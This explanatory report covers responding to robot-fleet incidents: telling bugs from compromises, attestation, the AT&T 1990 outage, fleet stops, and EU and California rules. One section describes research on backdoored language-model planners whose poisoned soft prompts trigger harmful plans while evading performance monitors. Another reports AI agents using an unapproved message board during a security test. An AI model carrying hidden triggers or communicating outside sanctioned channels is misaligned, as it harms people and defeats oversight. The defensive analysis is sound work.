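| File integrity | Files match the official release | Files usually match, unless the intruder sent new ones | Changed files, or hostile code only in memory |
| Test on a clean, isolated robot | It misbehaves under the same conditions | It misbehaves only if it receives the same orders | It behaves normally |
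| After disconnection | The behaviour continues | The behaviour usually stops once the robot has finished its orders | The behaviour continues |

Responders look for a common factor by comparing the affected robots with the rest. If 57 of 60 affected robots have version 8.3, which runs on 5% of the fleet, the version looks like the cause. But if nearly all the robots with version 8.3 are in one depot, the version, the location and contact between robots would explain the pattern about equally well. Responders can then check the exceptions, such as robots with version 8.3 elsewhere or version 8.2 in that depot.

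Command records help only if they are complete. Sabouri reports that Unitree robots stayed connected to the maker's servers through the tunnelling service CloudSail, which could allow access without the operator's knowledge. An operator of such robots could find nothing unusual in its own log and wrongly rule out false orders.

Reproducing the behaviour on clean robots is strong evidence of a design bug, but failing to reproduce it can be weak evidence against one. Suppose a bug causes the behaviour in 20% of test runs. Ten clean robots, tested once each, would all behave normally only 11% of the time (0.8^10), so ten normal runs would be clear evidence against a bug. If the bug caused the behaviour in 2% of runs, all ten robots would behave normally 82% of the time, and ten normal runs would be almost no evidence against it.

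The disconnection test has a similar weakness, because hostile code can detect that it has been disconnected and change its behaviour. The test also cannot distinguish an intruder in the command service from an ordinary server fault, since both stop affecting a robot that no longer receives orders. Responders should choose robots that are already parked, because a delay of just 50 milliseconds can make a remotely controlled four-legged robot miss a step on stairs, according to Sabouri.

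### What attestation can prove

Technicians can check the files on a few robots by hand, but attestation can check thousands within minutes. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing a single byte of a file gives a completely different hash. A typical check has four steps:

1. When the robot starts, a small program that nobody can overwrite calculates the hash of the next program and adds it to a register in a protected chip. Each program does the same for the one after it.
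2. The operator's server sends the robot a random number.
3. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the value with the one for the official release.

Software can change the register only by combining its old value with a new hash. If the old value is *R* and the hash of the next program is *m*, the new value is H(*R*, *m*), where H is the hash function. A hostile program that starts later can add more hashes, but it has no practical way to restore the official value without restarting the robot. The random number stops the robot from resending an old answer.

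This kind of check covers only what the robot loaded at start-up. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a program that is already running, the hostile code may exist only in memory, and the register still holds the official value. Restarting the robot would remove both the code and the evidence of it. The check also covers only the files the maker chose to include, and a maker might leave out maps and settings because they change often.

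If a robot's values match the official ones, it started with approved software, which may itself be faulty. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have passed this check because it came from the company. A half-finished update or an undocumented repair can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch alone does not prove a compromise. Responders should therefore check whether mismatches are more common among affected robots than among unaffected ones. They should also store the list of official values outside the command service, because an intruder in that service could replace it.

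### Combining the evidence

Responders can use Bayes' rule to combine several pieces of uncertain evidence. They start with the odds of a design bug versus a spreading compromise, as estimated before looking at the evidence. They then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is with a design bug than with a spreading compromise.

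Suppose an operator judges from past experience that a bug is 50 times as likely as a spreading compromise. It then finds that robots began to misbehave soon after being near an affected one, which is 20 times as likely with a compromise as with a bug. It also finds the behaviour in two unrelated software versions, which is 5 times as likely with a compromise. These numbers are invented.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability of a compromise |
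|---|---|---|
| None | 50 to 1 for a bug | 2% |
| Onset follows proximity | 2.5 to 1 for a bug | 29% |
| Two unrelated versions affected | 2 to 1 for a compromise | 67% |

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If those had been 500 to 1 in favour of a bug, the same evidence would leave a bug 5 times as probable as a compromise.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each diagnosis. If staff notice the proximity pattern in position records and again in Bluetooth logs, they have observed one fact twice. Counting it twice would raise the odds of a compromise to 40 to 1.

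Dependence can also be harder to spot. A bug that affects robots near each other is probably in the radio software, which two versions may well share even if their navigation software differs. So once responders know about the proximity pattern, finding both versions affected is less surprising if the cause is a bug. If this lowers the second ratio from 5 to 1.5, the final odds are 5 to 3 in favour of a bug.

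*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a program that does such updating automatically for the sensors of one machine. Whenever an anomaly detector raises alerts, the program revises the probability that each sensor is under attack. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats attacks on different sensors as independent. That assumption would be wrong for robots in a spreading compromise, because each affected robot makes its neighbours more likely to be affected.

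Responders can isolate the affected robots even when a bug is more likely than a compromise. Suppose failing to isolate them during a compromise does 20 times as much harm as isolating them needlessly during a bug. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of a compromise is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the example, the first piece of evidence is enough to justify it.

### A bug that spread like an infection

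On 15 January 1990, about half the calls on the long-distance network of the American telephone company AT&T failed for nine hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). The trouble passed from one switch, a computer that routes calls, to the next. AT&T (1990) published a technical account of how it started:

1. A switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered.
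2. When it was ready, it sent new calls to the switches connected to it. Each of these began to update its record to show that New York was working again.
3. Because of a software flaw, the processor doing the update was vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second, they damaged its data, and it shut down to restart.
4. A second processor took over, but it had the same flaw. Another pair of closely spaced calls shut it down too, which cut the switch off from the signalling network.

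When that switch recovered, it sent out its own backlog of calls and triggered the same failure in others (Burke 1995, *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper). The flaw was a single misplaced instruction, which made the program leave a block of code too early when the second call arrived, so a later step overwrote data that the switch needed.

AT&T's 1990 long-distance failure looked enough like an infection that a spokeswoman had to deny the same day that it was "a virus or worm" (Sims, 1990, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*). Responders who looked only at when each switch failed and which switches it had been in contact with would have suspected a spreading compromise. Checking the software version would not have corrected them quickly, because AT&T had loaded the faulty code into all 114 switches in mid-December (Neumann, 1990, *Cause of AT&T network failure*). The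 network had no unaffected version for comparison, and the code had worked normally for a month. Sims also reports that two rival companies used the new switching technology without problems, which was some evidence that the fault lay in AT&T's own software.

A file integrity check and a laboratory test would have pointed to a design bug. Every switch was running the program that AT&T had installed, and engineers later reproduced the failure in a laboratory. But a clean switch tested on its own would have worked normally, because the failure occurred only when two calls arrived within a hundredth of a second. To reproduce a failure in a robot fleet, responders may likewise have to replay the messages that a robot received from its neighbours, with their original timing.

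Even then, the replay shows only that the messages can trigger a flaw. An intruder could have sent them on purpose, so responders also have to find out who sent them and why. In AT&T's case, the messages were ordinary telephone calls.

AT&T's engineers restored service before they understood the flaw. They suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, so fewer messages reached the vulnerable processors. They returned to the old program the next day, and only then found the faulty code. Reducing the traffic between switches would probably have slowed a worm too.

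### A compromise that looks like a bug

A hidden trigger in a shared model can mislead responders in the other direction. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Binghamton University experiment in which a robot attacked a model hand. A large language model, which would normally run on a central server, planned the robot's actions. The researchers left it unchanged and altered only a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that accompanies each request and adapts the model to the robot's job. In most of their experiments, they did this by poisoning a tenth of the training examples.

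In tests on seven language models, the altered planners behaved normally on at least 99.4% of ordinary requests but produced the harmful plan for at least 97.3% of requests that contained a trigger. In a household simulator, five of the altered planners completed ordinary tasks slightly more often on average than unaltered ones, so a monitor for falling performance would have missed the change.

If a maker sent such a soft prompt to its whole fleet, nearly all the evidence would suggest a bug. Cases would be scattered, because they would occur only when somebody used a trigger. All the affected robots would have the same version of the soft prompt, and its hash would match the official release. The command records would contain requests from authorised users that were ordinary apart from an odd word. A clean robot with the same soft prompt would also misbehave if given the same request.

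The wording of the requests is the best clue. In one demonstration, the triggering request was "serve apple herical", and responders could find the trigger by deleting one word at a time. A design bug is very unlikely to turn a meaningless word into a workable plan for cutting someone's hand. Removing that word from future requests would not make the robots safe, because the planner could contain other triggers, and the researchers planted as many as 20 in one planner.

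Responders could also test the planner with random words. After the researchers planted ten triggers, other words set off a harmful plan in at most 2.5% of cases. At that rate, 200 random words would produce about five harmful plans, while an unaltered planner should produce none. A more careful attacker might lower the rate, so finding no harmful plans would not prove that the planner is safe.

Restoring an older soft prompt is a good first response to either a bug or a hidden trigger. The diagnosis matters afterwards, because if the maker mistakes a hidden trigger for a bug and trains a new soft prompt on the same poisoned examples, the trigger will return.

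Behaviour can also spread between AI systems without any change to their code. During a security test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents exchanged messages on an unapproved message board while taking part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. If robots plan with language models and read one another's messages, responders should save those messages too, because the files on every robot might be unchanged.

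### The first hour

The main US guidance on responding to security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST SP 800-61 revision 3, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that anomalies may have harmless or malicious causes. It gives no detailed steps because these change too often and differ too much between organisations. The following sequence applies its general advice to a robot fleet.

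In the first few minutes, staff deal with any robot that is endangering someone (how to stop robots safely is a separate problem), and one person takes charge. That person should not belong solely to the software team or the security team, since each may favour the diagnosis it knows best.

Staff then save the evidence before anyone restarts a robot. A restart erases the working memory, which may hold the only copy of hostile code or the only sign of a bug that slowly fills the memory. Copying 8 GB of memory over a mobile connection of 50 megabits per second takes about 21 minutes, so staff would copy it from a few robots and collect only the logs from the others. They also copy the server logs to storage that no command-service account can change. Nelson and colleagues recommend preserving the integrity and origin of such data, which staff can do by recording each copy's hash, when it was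 made and who made it.

At the same time, the operator freezes updates. The freeze should include maps, settings and automatic retraining. An intruder in the command service could lift an ordinary freeze, so disconnecting the machine that holds the key for signing updates is safer. A freeze also blocks urgent patches, so the operator could review it every few hours. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last.

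Next, staff isolate perhaps ten affected robots and ten healthy ones in a room that blocks radio signals. They leave the affected robots switched on, five with no connection and five with a cable connection to the command service. If only the five without a connection stop misbehaving, the cause is probably on the servers. The healthy robots run the same software in the same conditions for comparison.

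The operator cannot wait for the results before containing the problem. If the number of affected robots doubles every ten minutes, as in the earlier example, it can grow 64-fold in an hour. The table compares actions that staff might take in the meantime.

| Action | If it is a bug | If the command service is compromised | If a compromise is spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save logs and memory | Preserves error records | Preserves false orders | Preserves code that exists only in memory |
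| Freeze updates | Stops a faulty release | Closes one of the intruder's routes | Has little effect for a few hours |
| Switch off radio links between robots | Usually costs little | Usually costs little | Slows or stops the spread |
| Restart every robot | May help, but erases evidence | Robots may receive the same orders again | Robots may be taken over again |
| Restore the old version through the command service | Often solves the problem | The intruder may block or misuse the order | May reopen an old security hole |
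| Call all robots back to their depots | Clears the streets | Depends on servers the intruder controls | Brings affected and healthy robots together |

The first three actions are reasonable under any of the diagnoses, so staff can take them immediately. The last three can make things worse if the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a compromise that spreads by Bluetooth would spread more easily among 40 recalled robots parked side by side, yet recall is probably the most tempting of the three because it looks cautious.

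Nelson and colleagues also describe a strategy in which responders gather evidence by letting an intruder continue in a controlled environment. They warn that delaying containment can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or compromise other systems. A robot could also injure someone during the delay, so this strategy makes sense only with machines that cannot move.

By the end of the hour, staff should have checked the robots that seem healthy for the same signs. Nelson and colleagues warn that skipping this step can lead responders to underestimate an incident, which then continues unnoticed on other targets. They also advise taking reports from outsiders seriously. In Wuhan, such reports came from stranded passengers and the police.

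### Reporting to the authorities

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in connected products on the EU market, and severe incidents that affect or could affect the security of those products. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence of a malicious actor using it, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The duty also covers products that were on sale before the act's design rules take effect in December 2027. Some sectors are exempt, so each robot maker has to check whether its products are covered.

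The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, as Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) explains:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

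An ordinary bug with no effect on security does not seem to require a report, so whether manufacturers must report depends on a diagnosis that may still be uncertain after 24 hours. Hostile code recovered from one robot would probably count as reliable evidence of exploitation, but odds of 2 to 1 based on the pattern of onset might not. NCSC Ireland advises manufacturers not to delay the early warning to complete a deep technical analysis. In the warning they state whether they suspect malicious intent, and they can give an initial root cause in the 72-hour notification.

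The maker should prepare in advance to file a notification. Help Net Security reports that the new platform accepts notifications only through a web form, and that the maker must address each one to the correct national response team. If it chooses the wrong team, it may have to resubmit the notification. The correct team forwards the notification to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available.

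Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Such a notice would probably be most helpful to owners of only one or two robots.

These duties fall on the manufacturer, so an operator that buys its robots may be the first to see a compromise, yet these rules don't require it to report one. The manufacturer's 24 hours begin only when it becomes aware of the compromise. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with suppliers cover incident disclosure and information sharing. For a robot fleet, such a contract could require the operator to alert the manufacturer within an hour, and the manufacturer to warn its other customers.

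## How can thousands of robots be stopped safely?

A fleet stop, often called a kill switch, is a command or mechanism that halts many robots at once. It can limit harm before responders know whether the cause is a bug or a security compromise, but it can also cause accidents. In Wuhan, other drivers ran into robotaxis that had halted in the road. The risk depends on how and where each robot stops and how long it stays there.

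### How one machine stops

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table is based on *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots.

| Category | What the machine does | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power at once | Off |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts power | Off |
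| 2 | Brakes under control | On |

Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop, because the motors can no longer help with braking. It can still be the safest choice for a wheeled warehouse robot with spring-loaded brakes that clamp the wheels as soon as the power goes. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is not allowed for stopping a machine when there is danger. One reason is that the motors still have power, so a software fault could set the machine moving again.

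An emergency stop is a separate idea from these categories. One person triggers it by hand, as the motor maker Kollmorgen explains, and another standard, ISO 13850, covers its design. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop must stay in force until someone releases it, and the release may only permit a restart, not cause one.

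The condition about additional risks is hard to meet if a machine needs power to stay upright or in the air. A walking robot keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints, so it collapses onto whatever is beside it if it loses power. A four-rotor drone that lost power 50 metres up would hit the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance.

A Category 2 stop would keep a humanoid on its feet, but it is ruled out for emergencies. A Category 1 stop works better because the robot kneels before cutting the power. However, the motors stay on while the robot kneels, and it may not kneel properly if the fault is in its balance software. A separate safety controller can limit the danger by cutting the power after a fixed time, whether or not the robot has knelt.

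No finished international safety standard covers such robots yet. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the standard for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. A new standard for them, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*. A year later ISO listed it as a committee draft, which national experts comment on before a wider vote. A European project to adopt it began in March 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

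Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It would cover a humanoid in a car factory but not one that greets visitors at an amusement park.

### Where a robot should come to rest

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a minimal risk condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not specify where the car must stop, so a car stopped in a fast lane might meet it. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* partly fills this gap by requiring permit applicants to describe how their cars come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, including how they move a safe distance from traffic lanes where practicable.

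Other robots need conditions of their own. The ones in the table are suggestions, not quotations from a standard.

| Robot | Minimal risk condition | What the robot needs to reach it | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Parked off the road with its hazard lights on | Steering, brakes, working sensors and perhaps several minutes | Stop in its lane with hazard lights on |
| Drone | On the ground at a clear site, rotors off | Battery charge, its position and a list of landing sites | Descend slowly where it is |
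| Warehouse robot | Stationary, brakes on, load lowered, clear of fire exits | Brakes and a few seconds | Stop where it is |
| Humanoid | Load put down, kneeling or sitting, motors off | Balance and control of its joints for several seconds | Lower itself where it stands |

Robots in some of these conditions cannot wait for human help. A drone with ten minutes of battery left has to land within ten minutes, even if every technician is busy. A humanoid robot that stops while standing uses power to balance and will fall when its battery runs out.

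A robot can reach its minimal risk condition only if the parts it needs to get there still work. If a car's cameras have failed, looking for a parking space may be more dangerous than stopping in the lane. The operator therefore has to choose a condition that suits the fault, sometimes before knowing what the fault is.

### Four ways to trigger the stop

The problem that forces an operator to stop a fleet may also disable the stop mechanism, so the operator needs several mechanisms that do not depend on the same parts.

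| Mechanism | How it stops robots | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Command over the network | A server orders all or selected robots to stop | A lost connection, a failed server, or hostile code on the robot that ignores the order |
| Lost-heartbeat timer | Each robot stops when heartbeats from the server cease | An intruder who keeps sending heartbeats, or a crash of the program that runs the timer |
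| Local button | Somebody beside the robot presses it | Nobody is near, or the robot is moving too fast to reach |
| Independent safety controller | It cuts motor power if the robot breaks a limit or a stop order arrives | Dangerous behaviour within the limits, or a fault in the controller or its sensors |

If one mechanism fails, another can still stop the robots. If 1% of the invented fleet's 4,000 robots are out of contact when the operator sends the command, 40 robots will miss it, but their timers will stop them soon afterwards. If hostile code controls the main computers of 400 robots, a command and a timer that both run on those computers may fail together, and the operator then has to rely on the safety controllers.

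It makes sense to send the stop order to the safety controller as well as to the main computer. The controller could check the order, give the main computer 30 seconds to park the robot, and then cut the power. A humanoid would have to kneel within those 30 seconds.

A safety controller is independent only if someone who breaks into the command service cannot reprogram it. The safest design accepts new software only through a cable. However, technicians would then have to visit every robot to fix a bug in the controller, which would take 1,000 hours for 4,000 robots at 15 minutes each. An operator can make such a bug less likely by keeping the controller's program short and seldom changing it.

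### The trouble with lost-heartbeat timers

A lost-heartbeat timer still works when the network is down and a stop command cannot get through, but it also means that a network failure can stop many robots at once. Something like this may have happened in Wuhan, if the network explanation is correct.

A longer timer reduces the number of needless stops caused by short interruptions. Suppose the server sends each robot a heartbeat every second for ten hours a day, or 144 million heartbeats across the fleet, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If robots stop after three missing heartbeats in a row, the fleet has about 143 needless stops a day, compared with about one every 70 days if they wait for five.

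Real signal losses are not random, because robots lose contact in places such as underpasses. If each of 4,000 robots passes through one 40-second dead spot a day, a timer that stops a robot after five seconds without signal causes 4,000 needless stops a day, and a 60-second timer causes none. But the longer timer lets a robot travel further before it stops. In 60 seconds, a delivery robot at 6 km/h travels 100 metres and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 800.

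No reasonable timer is long enough to outlast a long outage. If the network is down for 20 minutes, every robot with a shorter timer will react, but the operator can choose how. A robot could slow down after five seconds without a heartbeat, and after 60 seconds finish any road crossing and park at the nearest safe place. It would stop on the spot only if it also detected a fault in itself. An outage would then leave thousands of robots parked, which is a nuisance, but few of them would be in front of traffic.

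A second network makes such outages rarer. The California DMV requires companies to monitor driverless cars through a redundant communications network, and to describe what the cars do if the link fails or gets worse. The second network should not share masts or power supplies with the first.

The European Union's regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time, but it also requires that an interruption of the network not lead to a hazardous situation. It does not give a number of seconds, so the manufacturer has to find one that satisfies both requirements.

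The timer also lets the operator stop robots when an intruder controls the command service. If an isolated machine signs the heartbeats with a cryptographic key, staff can stop the robots by unplugging that machine, because the intruder cannot forge the missing signatures. However, anyone who jams the radio signal in a street can also stop the robots there. Jamming is much less disruptive if the robots park themselves than if they halt where they are.

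### What an instant stop costs

Suppose all 4,000 robots are on the street when they receive an order to halt on the spot, and 1% of them halt in dangerous places, such as pedestrian crossings. Ten crews share the work of clearing these 40 robots, and each crew takes 30 minutes per robot, including travel. Each crew has four robots to clear, so the last ones wait two hours. The average wait is 75 minutes, which adds up to 50 robot-hours in dangerous places.

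The operator could instead give the robots two minutes to park. If only four then end up in dangerous places, the crews can clear them all within 30 minutes, so robots spend at most 2 robot-hours in those places. But 4,000 robots would keep driving with a fault that nobody understands for up to two minutes each, or up to 133 robot-hours in total.

Halting on the spot therefore avoids 133 robot-hours of suspect driving and adds 48 robot-hours of standing in dangerous places. With these invented numbers, halting is better only if an hour of suspect driving is more than about a third as dangerous as an hour standing on a crossing. Halting is clearly better if the robots have stopped recognising people, but if they are choosing needlessly long routes, they should park first.

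The crews limit how quickly the halted robots can be dealt with. The same ten crews need ten hours if 5% of the robots halt in dangerous places instead of 1%, or if 1% do so in a fleet of 20,000 cars, the size Waymo plans. Stopped robots may also slow the crews by blocking the streets.

### Actions short of a full stop

Many alarms justify something milder than halting everything.

| Action | Effect | Useful when | Main weakness |
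|---|---|---|---|
| No new tasks | The number of robots on the street falls as they finish their work | An alarm is vague | Too slow if people are in danger |
| Lower speed | Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter | Robots may be slow to detect obstacles | Robots spend twice as long on each crossing |
| Stop one software version | Robots with other versions continue | The fault follows an update | Depends on correct version records |
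| Stop one area | Robots elsewhere continue | The cause is local, such as a power cut | The fault may not stay in the area |
| Return in waves | Robots leave the street without crowding depots | The robots can still drive safely | Can spread a compromise that passes by radio |

If each delivery takes half an hour and the robots started at different times, a ban on new tasks takes half of them off the street within 15 minutes and all of them within 30. The ban costs some revenue but strands nobody, so an operator can use it even for alarms that often turn out to be false.

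Stopping only one version also makes mistakes less disruptive. If 200 robots run version 8.3 and all halt on the spot, about two will be in dangerous places, and two crews can clear them in half an hour. The stop order should select robots using the operator's own version records or attestation, because a compromised robot could report version 8.2 to avoid the stop.

Returning in waves matters because depots have narrow entrances. Suppose a depot with 40 robots can admit one every 30 seconds. If all 40 arrive at once, 39 have to wait on the pavement outside. If the server spaces their arrivals 30 seconds apart, none has to wait, and the last still gets in after about 20 minutes.

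These actions work well in sequence. The operator might ban new tasks at the first alarm, halve the robots' speed if a second measure confirms the alarm, and park the robots running one version if the evidence suggests that version is at fault. The operator should still be able to go straight to a full stop if robots are hurting people.

### When an intruder uses the fleet stop

Anyone who can stop 4,000 robots at once can also block a city's streets, or demand money by threatening to. A fleet stop therefore has to be protected against misuse, but that protection takes time that matters in an emergency.

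As the most basic protection, the operator signs each stop order with a secret key, and robots accept only orders with a valid signature. The signed text should include the robots it applies to, a serial number and an expiry time. Otherwise an intruder could record a genuine order from a drill and send it again during the rush hour. Checking the signature delays the stop by only milliseconds.

A signature does not protect the robots if an intruder has stolen the signing key. Under two-person approval, a robot obeys only an order signed by two different people. The robot has to count the signatures itself, because an intruder in the command service could skip a check done only on the server.

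Waiting two minutes for a second person lets the fleet drive for another 133 robot-hours. If a compromise doubles the number of affected robots every ten minutes, that number grows by about 15% during the wait. If the second person is asleep and takes 20 minutes to respond, the number quadruples.

A rate limit restricts how many robots one person can stop per minute. With a limit of 40, an intruder who used one stolen key for five minutes before being noticed could stop 200 robots instead of all 4,000. But an honest employee would need 100 minutes to stop the whole fleet. A sensible combination is to let one person stop up to 40 robots a minute and to remove the limit once a second person signs. One person could also be allowed to ban new tasks across the whole fleet, since a false ban would mainly cost money.

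None of this should apply to the emergency stop button on the robot itself, which one person must be able to use immediately. But the restart command should have at least as much protection as the stop command, because an intruder who restarted robots while technicians were lifting them off a crossing could injure someone.

### The Norwegian bus tests

A manufacturer's access to its vehicles can let it stop a whole fleet, even if nobody designed the access for that purpose. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses for this possibility inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL.

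Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, which Yutong could reach through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report that anyone had done so. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so it did not have this weakness.

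Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the bus's communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A bus could keep its communications unit separate from the steering and brakes and still be unable to drive if somebody remotely switched off its battery. Yutong's reply, as reported, does not address that possibility. The accounts do seem to disagree about the scope of updates, and a published diagram of the connections would help settle this.

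Newsday notes that the buses have human drivers. If the power failed, a driver could probably still steer to the kerb, as long as the steering and brakes worked. A robotaxi that lost power would have nobody on board to do this.

The bus's critical systems had only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter's staff can isolate them simply by removing the SIM card, according to Bus-News. Ruter also began to install a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus. However, these measures would also block or delay urgent security patches.

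Sustainable Bus points out that the risk comes from over-the-air updates and not from the country of manufacture, since other modern buses receive them too. The same applies to robots. An operator that buys robots should find out whether the maker can stop them, and whether the operator can block a stop order if the maker's servers are compromised.

### Who decides, and how to practise

The person on duty, even at night, needs the authority to stop robots without first asking a manager responsible for revenue. Written criteria make the decision easier. For example, the fleet operator could decide in advance that two reports of robots driving at people justify an immediate halt, while an unexplained rise in stops justifies only a ban on new tasks.

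A US national standard for industrial mobile robots gained a part on users' duties in 2026, according to the standards body ANSI. California requires robotaxi companies to plan for incidents as part of their safety case. The California DMV asks them to describe how they test those plans, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented emergency. They may discover that only one of the two people who approve a stop is on call at night, but they won't discover that some robots ignore the order.

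The operator has to stop real robots to find out whether they will obey a stop command, and a small drill is weak evidence. If 40 randomly chosen robots all stop, up to about 7% of the fleet, or nearly 300 robots, could still plausibly fail to. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, about 300 randomly chosen robots would all have to stop, the same sample size as in spot checks for hidden code.

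Testing every robot on its dock each night would be cheaper than testing robots while they are moving. The server sends a signed test order, the safety controller cuts the motor power, and the robot records the result. This would find robots with an expired key or a failed controller, but not a robot that kneels badly or parks on a tram line. To find those faults, the operator also has to test stops on robots in motion, preferably in a closed yard.

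### Starting again

After a fleet is stopped, the problem that led to the stop may still be present, and the robots' surroundings have changed. Passers-by may have pushed a delivery robot aside so that it no longer knows where it is, or a child may be sitting on it.

Under the European Union's regulation, a person must normally take a deliberate action to restart a machine. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that has paused for a dog can therefore drive on by itself, but after a fleet stop, it is hard to rule out a hazard without looking. If staff spend one minute looking through each robot's cameras, 20 people need 200 minutes to check the fleet.

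The operator can restart the robots in stages, as it would release an update. For example, it could start 40 robots, watch them for an hour, and then start 400. This also protects the servers, which might fail again if 4,000 robots requested maps and routes in the same second. AT&T had a similar problem in 1990, when telephone switches that were recovering caused neighbouring switches to fail.

### European rules from 2027

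The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The testing company Intertek says the 2026 changes to EU law did not move that date. The regulation should cover warehouse robots, humanoids in factories and probably pavement delivery robots. It excludes cars approved for the road, air transport and most household appliances, so robotaxis, drones and vacuum cleaners largely fall under other laws.

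Under the European Union's regulation, the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine receives information and alerts, and may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order, so a remote command to move should not override its detection of a person. The machine's control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

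One sentence in the rule could make fleet stops difficult, because it allows a supervisor to act on a machine, including stopping it, only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Nobody can watch 4,000 robots at once. Read literally, the rule would also prevent a supervisor from stopping a robot whose cameras had failed, although that robot may need stopping most. A timer that makes each robot stop itself when it loses the supervisor's heartbeat signal might avoid the problem. Guidance from the European Commission would be useful.

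*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains the main change in 2026: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves detailed requirements to sector laws. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a critical commentary from Social Europe. Until then, the general rules on stopping will apply to a robot with a learned control model, but the AI Act's specific duties, such as those on data quality, will not apply directly.

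### California's two-minute rule

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. An emergency official can send a company a message identifying an area by street address, junction or coordinates, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. Because the order applies only to that area, police can clear the streets around a fire without halting cars across the city.

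The two-minute deadline is for sending the direction, not for emptying the area. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 1.7 km in that time. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rule more strictly, stating that cars inside the zone must exit and no others may enter. But according to its statement of reasons, the department had reworded its definition of the area after commenters objected that the draft went beyond state law. The final text requires the company to issue the direction, which a car stuck behind a fire engine might be unable to follow.

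Companies must also answer calls to an emergency line within 30 seconds, and their remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, have it move as an official directs, or let the official move it. A company can manage this for one car at one fire, but if 100 police officers called about 100 stranded cars in the same minute, it would need close to 100 people to answer them all in time.

Forged messages are another risk, because the rules allow officials to use commonly available means of communication. A forged message could empty a district of robotaxis or send them all into neighbouring streets. When an official wants to use the system, a company has 30 business days to provide the information needed to begin. The company and the official could use that time to agree on a way to verify the sender.

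The California DMV can restrict a fleet without stopping it, for example by limiting the number of cars or where, when and in what weather they drive, or by requiring a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard. It can also immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their driving system. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has corrected the problem.
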